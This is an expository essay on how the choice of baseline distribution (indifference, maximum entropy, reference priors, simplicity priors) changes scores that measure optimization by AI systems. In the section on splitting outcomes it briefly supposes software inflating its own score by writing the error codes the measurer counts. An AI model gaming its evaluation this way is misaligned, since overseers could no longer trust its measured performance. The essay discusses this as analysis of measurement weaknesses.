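We can't always avoid the problem by choosing the most natural quantity, such as length. In an example from Novack, a man is thinking of two statements that can't both be true but could both be false, and he won't reveal what they are. We have no reason to favour either statement over its negation, so it seems we should give each a probability of 1/2. But then the two probabilities add up to 1, so the probability that both statements are false is 0, even though we know they could be. We can't choose the more natural description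 here, because we don't know what the statements describe.

The best-known example of the problem comes from Joseph Bertrand, who asked in 1888 how probable it is that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. Shackel's *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* goes through Bertrand's three answers. Fixing one end of the chord and choosing the other uniformly along the circumference gives 1/3. Choosing the chord's distance from the centre uniformly gives 1/2. Choosing its midpoint uniformly over the area of the circle gives 1/4. Producing a long chord therefore counts as 1.58, 1 or 2 bits of optimization, depending on which of these distributions is the baseline.

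### Splitting and merging outcomes

This problem also arises with discrete outcomes. Suppose a measurer gives equal weight to three outcomes, ranked best, middle and worst.

| List | Entries | Score of the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best, middle, worst | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Worst outcome split into 1,000 labelled variants | 1,002 | 9.97 bits |
| Middle and worst merged into "not the best" | 2 | 1 bit |
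| Best outcome split into 1,000 equally good variants | 1,002 | 0.003 bits |

The world is the same in each of these rows. The laws-of-physics example from the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* is an extreme version of the second row. If we name a million ways of breaking the laws of physics, leaving them intact scores about 20 bits.

If the three probabilities of 1/3 came from observed frequencies, splitting the worst outcome would only divide its 1/3 among the new outcomes, and the best outcome would still score 1.58 bits. Under equal weighting, each new label lowers the probability of every other outcome. A company whose software avoids crashes can therefore raise the software's score by listing every error code as a separate kind of failure. The software could do the same if it writes its own error codes and the measurer builds the list from them.

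Merging possibilities can produce contradictions. Norton repeats an example from Keynes about a book we haven't seen. We have no reason to think that its cover is red rather than not red, so we give red a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue, so the three probabilities add up to 3/2, which exceeds the maximum of 1.

An obvious remedy is to count only the most specific possibilities. For two coins, these are heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–heads and tails–tails, rather than "no heads, one head, two heads". Norton points out that the longer list gives the right probabilities only if somebody tossed the coins fairly and independently. If they are rare coins in a collector's cabinet, the collector may well have placed one heads up and the other tails up.

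Some things also have no most specific description. For example, any range of colours can be divided into narrower ranges without end. Norton considers giving equal ranges equal probabilities, but this has the same problem as the cube factory, because ranges that are equal by one measure can be unequal by another. The wavelengths from 400 to 500 nanometres and from 600 to 700 nanometres cover equal ranges, but measured by frequency, the same colours cover about 150 and 70 terahertz.

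Even where a finest list exists, it may not be the right one. Norton describes a diamond-shaped board of 13 squares, whose rows contain 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 squares, as do its columns. Someone has chosen a square by a method we don't know, and the target is the central column.

| What gets equal weight | Probability of the central column | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Each column | 1/5 | 2.32 bits |
| Each square | 5/13 | 1.38 bits |
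| Each row, then each square within it | 43/75 | 0.80 bits |

No distribution gives equal weight to all the rows and to all the columns. The top and bottom rows have one square each, and both squares are in the central column. Weighting the rows equally therefore gives that column at least 2/5, while weighting the columns equally gives it exactly 1/5. The board looks the same after a quarter turn, so we have no reason to prefer rows to columns. Weighting the squares equally avoids the conflict, but we still don't know that the person chose a square directly instead of choosing a row first.

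### Letting the problem choose the quantity

Shackel divides the attempts to solve Bertrand's paradox into two strategies. The distinction strategy treats Bertrand's question as several questions, each with its own answer. The well-posing strategy tries to show that the question has a single answer.

E. T. Jaynes tried the well-posing strategy in 1973. Bertrand's question doesn't mention the circle's size or position, so Jaynes argued that the answer shouldn't depend on them. If someone tosses straws onto a floor where two observers have drawn circles in slightly different places, both observers should get the same probability. Jaynes proved that this requirement alone determines the distribution. If the circle has radius $R$, the probability that a chord passes within a distance $s$ of the centre is $s/R$. The chord is longer than the side of the triangle when $s$ is less than $R/2$, so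 the answer is 1/2.

Van Fraassen uses the same kind of reasoning to defend Buffon's answer. If we treat the sine of the needle's angle as uniform, instead of the angle itself, the probability of crossing a line is 1/4. Turning the floor shouldn't matter, and a uniform angle remains uniform when we do, but a uniform sine is no longer uniform when measured in the new direction.

Shackel thinks Jaynes answered a narrower question than Bertrand's. A chord in one circle has a matching chord in another circle only if both lie on the same straight line. This is true of straws tossed across a floor, but Bertrand did not specify that the chords are produced this way.

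The method can also make edge, area and volume agree in the cube factory. Van Fraassen explains that if the unit of measurement shouldn't matter, equal ratios must get equal probabilities, so an edge between 0.5 and 1 cm is as likely as one between 1 and 2 cm. This works only if the range excludes zero, so someone must choose a smallest possible cube. If its edge is 0.5 cm, a cube of at most 1 cm scores 1 bit. If it is 0.1 cm, the score is 0.38 bits, and if it is 0.001 cm, the score is 0.14 bits. The measurer no longer has to choose between length and volume, but the score now depends on the lower limit.

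In other cases, the method gives contradictory answers. Suppose a glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each, and the target is at least 5 cc of water. Van Fraassen, following Peter Milne, applies the equal-ratios rule to water as a fraction of the whole, which gives the target a probability of 0.267 (1.9 bits), and to the ratio of wine to water, which gives 0.5 (1 bit). Jaynes conceded that the wine-and-water problem remained ambiguous.

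Swanson builds a version of the principle within formal logic that avoids contradictions because it requires much less. If exchanging certain symbols leaves the background assumptions unchanged, the exchange must leave the probabilities unchanged too. For Bertrand's chord, this implies only that rotating the circle makes no difference, so every answer from 0 to 1 is still possible.

Swanson's principle still depends on which variables we define. Suppose $c$ is an unknown number between 0 and 1. The principle alone implies nothing about where $c$ lies. If we also define $d = 1 - c$, the distribution of $c$ has to be symmetric around 1/2. A different definition of $d$ instead gives $c$ a probability of exactly 1/2 of lying below 1/3. Swanson explains that the definition matters because, once two numbers are related in this way, the assumptions no longer determine which was the original. A measurer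 using this principle could therefore change the baseline just by defining another variable.

### Averaging over the ways of choosing

Louis Marinoff adopted the distinction strategy in 1994 and described seven procedures for drawing a random chord, each with its own answer. Van Fraassen had already objected to this kind of solution because the principle of indifference was supposed to determine which quantity is uniform. If someone tells us the quantity, we don't need the principle.

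Shackel adds that not knowing the procedure is also ignorance, so the principle should apply to procedures too. Giving equal weight to Bertrand's three methods produces an average of 13/36, but this depends on a finite list of methods, and adding a fourth would change the answer. Averaging over all possible distributions avoids the list but requires a weight for each distribution. Shackel argues that choosing these weights is Bertrand's problem again, one level up, and that it will recur at every further level.

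In *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) replies to Shackel's 2024 book by dividing the range of possibilities into cells of equal size. With two cells, for example, a process might always land in the left cell, always in the right, or in each half the time. The left cell's average probability over these three processes is (1 + 0 + 1/2)/3 = 1/2. Sassoli de Bianchi proves more generally that if the weights on the processes don't change when we swap equal cells, each cell must receive the same average probability. Every such weighting therefore leads to the uniform distribution, so the regress stops.

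The cells still have to be equal in some respect. For the cube factory, cells of equal edge length give the 1 cm target a probability of 1/2, and cells of equal volume give it 1/8. Sassoli de Bianchi accepts this limitation and proves that no averaging procedure can remove it, because no distribution stays the same both when equal cells are swapped and when they are stretched. A physical description of the process has to define size. For example, tossing a stick across the circle gives 1/2, tossing two pebbles onto its circumference gives 1/3, and tossing one pebble inside it to mark the midpoint gives 1/4. This answers the regress well, but it relies on detailed knowledge of the process rather than on ignorance.

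### Symmetry in the mechanism and in the description

When someone shuffles a deck of cards well, each of the 52 cards is equally likely to end up on top. A machine that always puts the ace of spades there scores $\log_2 52$, or about 5.7 bits. Repeated shuffling puts the ace on top about once in 52 times, so treating "ace of spades" and "another card" as two equally likely possibilities, which would give a score of 1 bit, uses the wrong default.

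Someone who knows nothing about how manufacturers pack a new deck of 52 cards has no reason to expect one card on top rather than another. But if every deck leaves the factory in the same order, the top card is always the same, say the ace of spades. Equal weights would then credit a machine with 5.7 bits for having the ace on top, even if it left the deck in its box.

Norton suggests that the principle gets its appeal from coins and dice, whose physical make-up gives each outcome the same chance. The principle extends the phrase "no reason to favour one over the other" from these cases to ones where no such mechanism exists. We can tell the cases apart by exchanging the objects instead of their names. If we exchange two cards before a thorough shuffle, each still comes out on top equally often. In the cube factory, we learn nothing about how many small cubes the factory makes by exchanging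 the words "small" and "large".

A measurer can sometimes create the symmetry by randomizing the starting arrangement. If somebody tosses a coin for each object in the room before every trial, and only the robot moves the objects afterwards, the robot's score of 10 bits is justified. A simulator can do the same with a random number generator. Splitting "untidy" into a thousand variants then has no effect, because the coin tosses determine how often each arrangement occurs. However, the tosses make the arrangements equally likely only at the start of the trial, so the default changes if the owner still comes home and tidies up.

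## Maximum entropy and reference priors

Equal weighting uses no information beyond the list of possibilities. A measurer often knows something more, such as an average from past records, but not enough to work out a whole distribution. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) recommends choosing the distribution with the most entropy among those that agree with the known facts. If the only known fact is a finite list of possibilities, this rule gives them all the same probability, so the principle of indifference is a special case.

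The facts have to be precise enough to check against a proposed distribution, such as "on average, nine of the ten objects are in place" rather than "the owner is fairly tidy".

### A die with a known average

Jaynes's best-known example, from lectures published in 1963, is a die whose rolls average 4.5 instead of the 3.5 expected of a fair die. Many distributions have this average. For example, the die might show only threes and sixes, equally often. The distribution with the most entropy multiplies the probability by the same factor $r$ from each face to the next:

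$$p_k = \frac{r^k}{r + r^2 + \dots + r^6}$$

An average of 4.5 requires $r \approx 1.449$.

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair die | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Average of 4.5 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

A machine that makes the die land on six gets a score of 2.6 bits if the default is a fair die, and 1.5 bits if the default is the distribution in the second row. If the average were 2.5, the probabilities would be reversed and the score would be 4.2 bits.

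Jaynes supports the rule with a counting argument. Most long sequences of rolls with the right average have frequencies close to the maximum entropy distribution. For a thousand rolls, there are more than 2<sup>1,300</sup> times as many sequences with the frequencies in the second row as there are sequences with half threes and half sixes.

Maximum entropy reasoning justifies a prediction only if the known facts include every constraint at work. Jaynes points out that a failed prediction can be useful because it reveals a missing constraint. Around 1900, physicists using this kind of reasoning predicted the wrong heat capacities, and the missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels. But someone measuring optimization interprets a gap between the default and the outcome as the work of the system, so if the default leaves out a constraint, they will wrongly attribute that constraint's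 effect to the system.

Suppose records from evenings without the robot show that nine of the ten objects are in place on average. Jaynes proves that when only the average number of successes is known, the trials are independent under the maximum entropy distribution. Each object is then in place with probability 0.9, as in the neat lodger's room, and a fully tidy room scores 1.5 bits. If the owner actually tidies everything on nine evenings out of ten and leaves everything out on the tenth, the average is the same but a fully tidy room scores only 0.15 bits. In that case, a seller who publishes only the average raises the robot's score by more than one bit.

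The score also still depends on how we list the possibilities. The calculation above maximizes entropy over the 1,024 arrangements. If we instead maximize it over the 11 possible counts, with the same average of nine, the fully tidy room has a probability of about 0.5 and scores about 1 bit.

### The base distribution

For a continuous quantity, the obvious version of entropy is $-\int p(x)\log p(x)\,dx$, but its value depends on how we express the quantity. In the cube factory, we get the same conflicting scores as with the principle of indifference, depending on whether we maximize entropy over edge lengths or over volumes.

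Jaynes derives a different formula by starting with discrete points and packing them ever more closely:

$$H = -\int p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\,dx$$

Here $m(x)$ is proportional to the density of the points. Re-expressing $x$ changes $p$ and $m$ in the same way, so $H$ stays the same. If $m$ is scaled to a total of 1, $H$ is minus the relative entropy of $p$ from $m$. Maximizing entropy then means choosing the $p$ closest to the base distribution $m$ that agrees with the facts.

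Suppose the known fact is that some utility $u$ has an average of $U$. The closest distribution to $m$ with this average is

$$q(x) = \frac{m(x)\,e^{\beta u(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and $\beta$ is chosen to give the right average. To see why, take any distribution $p$ with the same average. Since $\ln (q/m) = \beta u - \ln Z$, we have, in nats,

$$D(p\,\|\,m) = D(p\,\|\,q) + \beta U - \ln Z.$$

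The last two terms are the same for every such $p$. The first is zero if $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so $q$ is the closest.

Statisticians call this exponential tilting. If $m$ is the distribution for the coin-tossed room, $u$ is the number of objects in place and $\beta = \ln 9$, tilting multiplies each object's odds of being in place by nine, which gives the distribution for the neat lodger's room. The same formula gives the best policy when a designer penalizes an agent for deviating from a reference policy, and it underlies a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness.

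With no facts to impose, $\beta$ is zero and the answer is $m$. Minimizing relative entropy therefore updates a baseline that someone has to supply first. Jaynes acknowledges this and describes $m$ as the distribution for complete ignorance. He calls the problem of finding it ancient and tries to solve it with the kind of symmetry argument he later applied to Bertrand's chords.

Known facts can make the choice of $m$ matter less. The table compares two choices of $m$ for the cube factory, with and without knowing that the average edge is 1 cm.

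| Target | Base uniform in edge | Base uniform in volume | Edge base, average known | Volume base, average known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge at most 1 cm | 1 bit | 3 bits | 1 bit | 0.9 bits |
| Edge at most 0.1 cm | 4.3 bits | 13.0 bits | 4.3 bits | 8.6 bits |

Knowing the average removes almost all of the disagreement about the easy target, but only half of the disagreement about the difficult one. This is a serious limitation for measuring optimization, because the highest scores come from outcomes that are very unlikely by default, and an average is little help in estimating how unlikely they are.

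### Bertrand's chords again

Shackel and Rowbottom (2020) argue in *Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle* that maximum entropy does no better than the principle of indifference at determining the probability that a chord is longer than the side of the inscribed triangle. They argue that it also creates a new paradox.

Their starting point is that the set of chords has no natural measure of size, as a line has length. To define probabilities for chords, we have to match them with something that does have one, such as angles or distances from the centre. There are infinitely many ways to do this. Choosing the resulting distribution with the most entropy looks like an unbiased way to decide, but the argument against it runs as follows:

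1. The entropy of a continuous distribution can be infinite. Infinitely many distributions over chords have infinite entropy, so they tie for the maximum.
2. If the tied distributions disagree about the probability of a long chord, Bertrand's paradox returns.
3. Suppose they agree. If one of them gave long chords a probability above 1/2, we could exchange the long chords with the rest and get another tied distribution that gave them less than 1/2. The agreed probability must therefore be exactly 1/2.
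4. The same reasoning applies to chords shorter than half the triangle's side, and to chords between half the side and the whole side. Each of these groups must also have a probability of 1/2.
5. But these two groups together make up all the chords that aren't long. Their probabilities should add up to 1/2, and they add up to 1.

We could exclude the distributions with infinite entropy, but Shackel and Rowbottom object that these are the least biased, the ones the rule was supposed to favour. Excluding them also doesn't solve the original problem, because two of Bertrand's own distributions still tie as maximally uncertain and assign different probabilities to a long chord.

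The argument depends on leaving the base distribution $m$ open. Once someone fixes $m$, relative entropy has a unique minimum at $m$, so there is no tie. Shackel and Rowbottom reply in a note that relative entropy requires a starting distribution, which we don't have for the chords. The new paradox is therefore a problem for anyone who hopes that maximum entropy will provide the base, but not for a measurer who already has a defensible base or whose simulator has a finite number of states.

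### Conflict with conditioning

The usual way to learn from new information is to condition on it, which means discarding the possibilities it rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued in 1971 that maximum entropy conflicts with this. Before we know the die's average, the rule gives each face a probability of 1/6, so a three or a four has probability 1/3. After we learn the average, the rule gives these two faces a combined probability below 1/3 unless the average is 3.5. For example, if the average is 4.5, their combined probability is 0.28.

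If we learn by conditioning, our present probability must equal the average of our possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. When none of those later probabilities exceeds 1/3, their weighted average can be 1/3 only if every one with nonzero weight is exactly 1/3. Someone who follows the rule would therefore have to be certain beforehand that the average will be 3.5.

Teddy Seidenfeld extended this objection to minimum relative entropy in *Entropy and Uncertainty* (1986). He also proved that the answer can change with the set of possibilities the measurer distinguishes, even if the known facts stay the same. The tidy room's scores of 1.5 bits and 1 bit are an example.

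Jaynes and others replied that "the expected value is 4.5" is a restriction on which distributions are acceptable, not an event that the die could produce, so it has no prior probability and we can't condition on it. This is reasonable if the average comes from, say, an engineer's specification. But if it comes from a record of rolls, the record is an event. In the forum discussion *The zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates*, one contributor asks why anyone with such a record would maximize entropy instead of starting with a prior over sequences and applying Bayes' theorem.

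The result then depends on that prior. Jaynes describes a robot that gives every sequence of coin tosses the same probability, so whatever it observes, it still gives the next toss a 1/2 chance of landing heads. Similarly, if all sequences of die rolls are equally likely, a long run with an average of 4.5 leaves the chance of a six on the next roll at 1/6. But a roll picked at random from that run has a probability of about 0.35 of being a six, as the maximum entropy rule implies. The counting argument applies to rolls that contributed to the average, whereas a default distribution usually has to describe future rolls.

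Other priors bring conditioning much closer to maximum entropy. Suppose a three-sided die has a long-run average of 2.5, and the prior is uniform over all possible probabilities for its three faces. Conditioning on the average gives faces one, two and three probabilities of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625, while maximum entropy gives 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. The score for rolling a three differs by only 0.02 bits, so the conflict in principle between the two methods makes very little practical difference here.

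In 1987, Brian Skyrms suggested another reply, treating the rule as a guide to supposing something rather than learning it. This suits baselines quite well, because a measurer who asks what would have happened without the system is making a supposition. But it doesn't settle which base distribution to start from.

### Jeffreys and reference priors

Suppose someone adjusts a coin so that its bias, meaning its chance of landing heads, is at least 0.9. To score the adjustment, we need a distribution for the bias before the adjustment. If the bias is uniform between 0 and 1, a bias of at least 0.9 has a probability of 0.10, and the adjustment scores 3.3 bits. We could also describe the coin by its chance of landing heads twice in a row, which is the square of the bias. A bias of at least 0.9 corresponds to a chance of at least 0.81. If this chance is uniform between 0 and 1 instead, that outcome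 has a probability of 0.19, and the same adjustment scores 2.4 bits.

Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule in 1946 that avoids this problem. It requires a model, $p(x \mid \theta)$, which gives the probability of data $x$ when the unknown parameter is $\theta$. The Fisher information,

$$I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{\partial^2}{\partial\theta^2}\ln p(x\mid\theta)\right],$$

expresses how well the data can distinguish $\theta$ from values close to it. Jeffreys's prior is proportional to $\sqrt{I(\theta)}$. If we replace $\theta$ with another parameter $\phi$, the Fisher information is multiplied by $(d\theta/d\phi)^2$. Its square root is therefore multiplied by the size of $d\theta/d\phi$, which is exactly how a probability density changes. Everyone who starts with the same model gets the same probabilities, whichever parameter they use.

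For a coin toss, $I(\theta) = 1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, so the prior is

$$\pi(\theta) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}},$$

where the $\pi$ on the right is the number 3.14. This density is highest near 0 and 1, where a small change in the bias makes the most difference to what we are likely to observe. A bias of at least 0.9 has a probability of about 0.20, so the adjustment scores 2.3 bits. Squaring the bias no longer changes the score.

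José Bernardo introduced reference priors in 1979, using a different idea. A good prior for scientific reporting should contribute as little as possible compared with the data. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The formal definition of reference priors*, describe the goal as a prior that is "maximally dominated by the data". They measure how much an experiment is expected to teach us by the average relative entropy of the posterior (the distribution after seeing the data) from the prior:

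$$I\{\pi\} = \int p(x)\,D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi\big)\,dx$$

The prior that maximizes expected information gain for one experiment may be strange. A single coin toss provides an expected 0.28 bits about the coin's bias under a uniform prior and 0.44 bits under Jeffreys's. Under a prior that gives equal probability to a two-headed and a two-tailed coin, one toss provides a whole bit, but a second toss adds nothing. Berger and colleagues therefore imagine repeating the experiment $k$ times and look for the prior with the largest expected gain as $k$ grows without limit.

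Under standard conditions, this produces Jeffreys's prior for a model with one continuous parameter. For the coin, the advantage of Jeffreys's prior over the uniform prior settles at about 0.2 bits. *Generalized mutual information and their reference priors under Csizar f-divergence* (2023) proves that Jeffreys's prior also maximizes a broader class of information measures when there are no further constraints, so the result doesn't depend entirely on relative entropy.

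### Dependence on the experiment and the question

A reference prior removes one arbitrary choice but introduces others. Bernardo (2005), in *Reference Analysis*, calls the method objective only in the sense that its results depend on nothing but the assumed model and the observed data. The model includes the plan of the experiment.

Suppose one person plans to toss the coin a fixed number of times, and another plans to toss it until it has landed heads $r$ times. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) gives the priors for the two plans:

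$$\pi_{\text{fixed}}(\theta) \propto \theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}, \qquad \pi_{\text{stop}}(\theta) \propto \theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$$

The second prior gives more weight to small biases because a coin that rarely lands heads needs more tosses to reach $r$ heads, $r/\theta$ on average, and more tosses provide more information about the bias. The textbook section *The likelihood principle and reference priors* objects that the analysis then depends on the experimenter's intentions. This violates the likelihood principle, which says that only the probability of the data actually observed should matter. The objection is even simpler for a baseline, because the coin's bias before the adjustment doesn't depend on how somebody plans to toss it.

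The prior can also depend on what we want to know. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the reference prior is the same for both parameters but different for the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Rejoinder to Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun*, conclude from this example that probably no prior is best for every question.

The choice of prior can make a large difference when there are many possible outcomes. *Overall Objective Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2015) gives an example with 1,000 categories and only three observations, two in category 240 and one in category 876. Jeffreys's prior in effect adds half an observation to every category, so the 998 empty categories get 499 imaginary observations between them. Category 240 gets a probability of 2.5/503, or about 0.005, although two of the three observations fell there.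 Berger and colleagues recommend adding only 1/1,000 of an observation to each category, which raises the probability to about 0.5.

If the three observations are trials without an AI system, and the system then produces outcome 240, it scores 7.7 bits with Jeffreys's prior and 1 bit with the alternative. Before any trials, both priors give each category a probability of 1/1,000, so the system would score 10 bits with either, the same as under equal weighting. With these priors, the score doesn't depend on how a parameter is expressed, but it still depends on how the outcomes are listed, so splitting one category into several would change it.

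Another example from Berger and colleagues is relevant to measuring impact. Suppose we measure changes in a large number of variables, each with random error of variance 1, and want the average squared change. If nothing has changed, the readings have an average square of about 1, all of it due to error. Jeffreys's prior for this model is uniform over the changes and leads to an estimate of about 2 when the true value is 0, so an idle system would seem to have had a substantial impact. Measuring more variables only concentrates the posterior distribution more sharply around the wrong value.

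### Infinite total weight

The prior for the plan to stop after $r$ heads has another problem. Its factor $1/\theta$ makes the total weight near zero infinite, so we can't scale the prior to have a total weight of 1. Statisticians call such a prior improper. It doesn't define a probability that the bias is at least 0.9, so it doesn't define a score.

We can make the prior proper by assuming that the bias is above some minimum, but the score then depends on that minimum. The score is 3.2 bits if the minimum is 0.01, 4.5 bits if it is one in a million and 5.5 bits if it is one in a trillion. The coin prior that Jaynes derives from symmetry, $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, has infinite weight at both ends. If we cut off equal amounts at each end, the score approaches 1 bit as the cuts get smaller.

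Improper priors are common in statistics because combining them with data usually produces a posterior with a finite total. Berger and colleagues justify using them by restricting the parameter to a bounded range and then widening the range. For any given data, the resulting posteriors approach the one from the improper prior, as long as that posterior has a finite total. They also require the approximation to be good on average over the data the model predicts. This justification doesn't help someone measuring without data, because the prior probabilities don't converge to useful values as the range widens.

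Replacing an improper prior with a very wide proper one can be worse than keeping it. Berger and colleagues explain that when the improper prior fails, the computation usually breaks down in an obvious way. A wide proper prior in the same situation gives a normal-looking answer that depends on the chosen width.

### When data cannot correct the default

Whether these priors make good baselines depends on how much evidence there is about the default. Suppose that before anyone adjusted the coin, it landed heads in nine of ten tosses, including the last. The table gives the score for the adjustment with and without this record.

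| Prior for the original bias | No record | Nine heads in ten tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.3 bits | 1.7 bits |
| Jeffreys, fixed number of tosses | 2.3 bits | 1.2 bits |
| Jeffreys, stop at the ninth head | undefined | 1.3 bits |

After ten tosses, every prior has a score and the gap between the first two has halved. With 90 heads in 100 tosses, that gap falls below 0.2 bits. More generally, in well-behaved models with a fixed number of parameters, the prior's influence becomes second-order as the data accumulate (*Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun*, 2015). In *The selection of prior distributions by formal rules*, Kass and Wasserman (1996) accept Jeffreys's rules for large samples but call it dangerous to trust any default prior when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters.

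A measurer who can run many trials without the AI system can therefore start with a reference prior, because the trial data will mostly determine the baseline. But many baselines describe a world without the system that nobody can observe, because the system is already running. The prior then determines the whole score. A reference prior maximizes what we expect to learn from future data, which is sensible for someone about to collect that data but gives no reason to think the resulting distribution describes what would have happened without the system.

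A weaker defence of these priors is that they are useful conventions. Kass and Wasserman describe how Jeffreys moved from the idea that a prior could be the unique representation of ignorance to the view that people should choose priors by convention. A convention can make scores comparable and prevent a measurer from choosing a more favourable parameter afterwards, provided that it also fixes the model, the list of outcomes and the sampling plan. Under such a convention, the adjusted coin's score of 2.3 bits is reproducible, but a buyer can't infer from it how often the coin would have met the target if nobody had adjusted it.

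## Simplicity as the default

Equal weights are impossible on an infinite list, because they would add up to infinity. A default based on simplicity covers everything a computer program can describe, and avoids this problem by giving more weight to whatever has a shorter program.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the example of a trillion zeros, which a short loop can print. Most strings of that length have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far more long strings than short programs.

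The universal prior gives each string $x$ a weight of $2^{-K(x)}$, so every extra bit in the shortest program that produces $x$ halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 version adds up the weights of all the programs that produce $x$, which gives the probability that a computer will produce $x$ if coin tosses supply its program.

Suppose we describe the room by ten digits, with a 1 for each object in place, and use a very small programming language. A program that starts with 0 has one more digit, which the computer prints ten times. A program that starts with 1 has ten more digits, which the computer prints unchanged. The program for the fully tidy room is 01, which is 2 bits long, while an ordinary mess takes 11 bits. A robot that tidies the room therefore scores about 2 bits with this default, compared with 10 bits when the default is coin tosses.

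Dingle and Hutter (2026), in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, give some reason to expect a drop like this in general. They argue that the best and worst solutions to a problem tend to have low complexity under certain circumstances. If so, equal weights make extreme results look more surprising than they should. But a short description of an outcome isn't evidence that the outcome would have happened anyway. The small language, for example, implies that an untouched room has a one-in-four chance of being perfectly tidy, and a few weeks of records could show that this is wrong.

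### Changing the language

Program lengths depend on the programming language. The usual reply is the invariance theorem, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) states for a universal machine $U$, one that can run the programs of every other machine. For any machine $T$ there is a constant $b_T$ such that

$$K_U(x) \le K_T(x) + b_T \quad \text{for all } x.$$

The proof uses a translator. If $T$ prints $x$ from some program, $U$ can print $x$ from the same program with a fixed prefix that identifies $T$. Some universal machines lack this property because they need a longer translation. If two machines both have it, their complexities for any string differ by at most a constant that depends on the machines but not on the string.

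To see how much a constant can matter, suppose a second small language is the same as the first, except that its two short programs print 1101001011 and 0010110100.

| Arrangement | Shortest program, first language | Shortest program, second language |
|---|---|---|
| All ten objects in place | 2 bits | 11 bits |
| 1101001011 (six in place) | 11 bits | 2 bits |

Switching from the first language to the second changes no arrangement's complexity by more than 9 bits. But judging by the shortest programs, the tidy arrangement is 512 times as probable as this particular mess in the first language and only 1/512 as probable in the second. The switch raises the robot's score for tidying from 2 bits to 11.

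These languages can describe only the room, but the trick also works with universal languages. Given any universal language, we can put a 1 in front of every program and let the program 0 print a string of our choice. That string then has a complexity of 1 bit, and the complexity of every other string rises by at most 1 bit. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) points out that a suitable language can make the complexity of any single string arbitrary.

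Kolmogorov expected complexity estimates from different reasonable languages to agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, according to a passage quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). A difference of 100 bits changes a probability by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>.

Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) explains when the constant is harmless. For two fixed languages, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks to zero as strings get longer. But if we fix the string before choosing the languages, as we do when scoring a single outcome, the difference can be anything.

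The universal prior has a better justification as a method of prediction. Suppose a forecaster who gives an event probability $p$ loses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits when it happens. If the forecaster averages many prediction rules and gives one of them a starting weight of $w$, the forecaster's total loss never exceeds that rule's by more than $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. With a weight of 2<sup>−20</sup>, the extra loss is at most 20 bits, however long the forecasting continues. Sterkenburg points out that this guarantee requires only that every rule has some weight, not that simpler rules have more.

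With enough data, the choice of language often matters less. However, the universal prior is not computable, so anyone who uses it has to approximate it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that the prior's defenders can't answer both the objection about language and the objection about computability, because no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the prior. If the baseline describes an unobserved world without the AI system, there may be no data to correct the choice of language.

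### Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter use simplicity to weight environments instead of outcomes. They describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formal version, an agent exchanges actions, observations and rewards with an environment, and the total reward never exceeds 1. The intelligence of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

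where the sum runs over all computable environments $\mu$ of this kind, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the policy can expect in $\mu$.

One of their examples is a game that rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. Suppose the shortest program for this game is 20 bits long and the shortest program for chess is 500. The simple game then counts 2<sup>480</sup> times as much as chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, therefore gets a very low score, while an agent that can learn simple patterns in many environments gets a higher one.

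The weights depend on how complex an environment is, which can differ a lot from how difficult it is. For example, a very complicated world that always gives full reward is easy. Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for preferring the simplest explanation of what they observe (Occam's razor), so they weight the environments that the agent must explain. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

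The measure cannot be computed exactly. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by generating random programs and testing the agent in the environments those programs describe, which requires choosing a programming language. They acknowledge that changing the reference machine, which defines program length, can change which of two agents scores as more intelligent. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple.

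### Choosing the machine to suit the policy

Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that the effect can be almost as large as the scale allows. The proof uses the fact that mixing a universal prior with any computable environment produces another universal prior, as long as the original keeps some weight.

Suppose the added environment has two buttons. The agent gets full reward forever if it presses the right button first, and nothing forever if it presses the left button first. Suppose also that this environment has a weight of 1,023/1,024 and that all the original weights are multiplied by 1/1,024.

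| Policy | Score with the original prior | Score with the new prior |
|---|---|---|
| Presses left first | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| Presses right first | 0.1 | 0.9991 |

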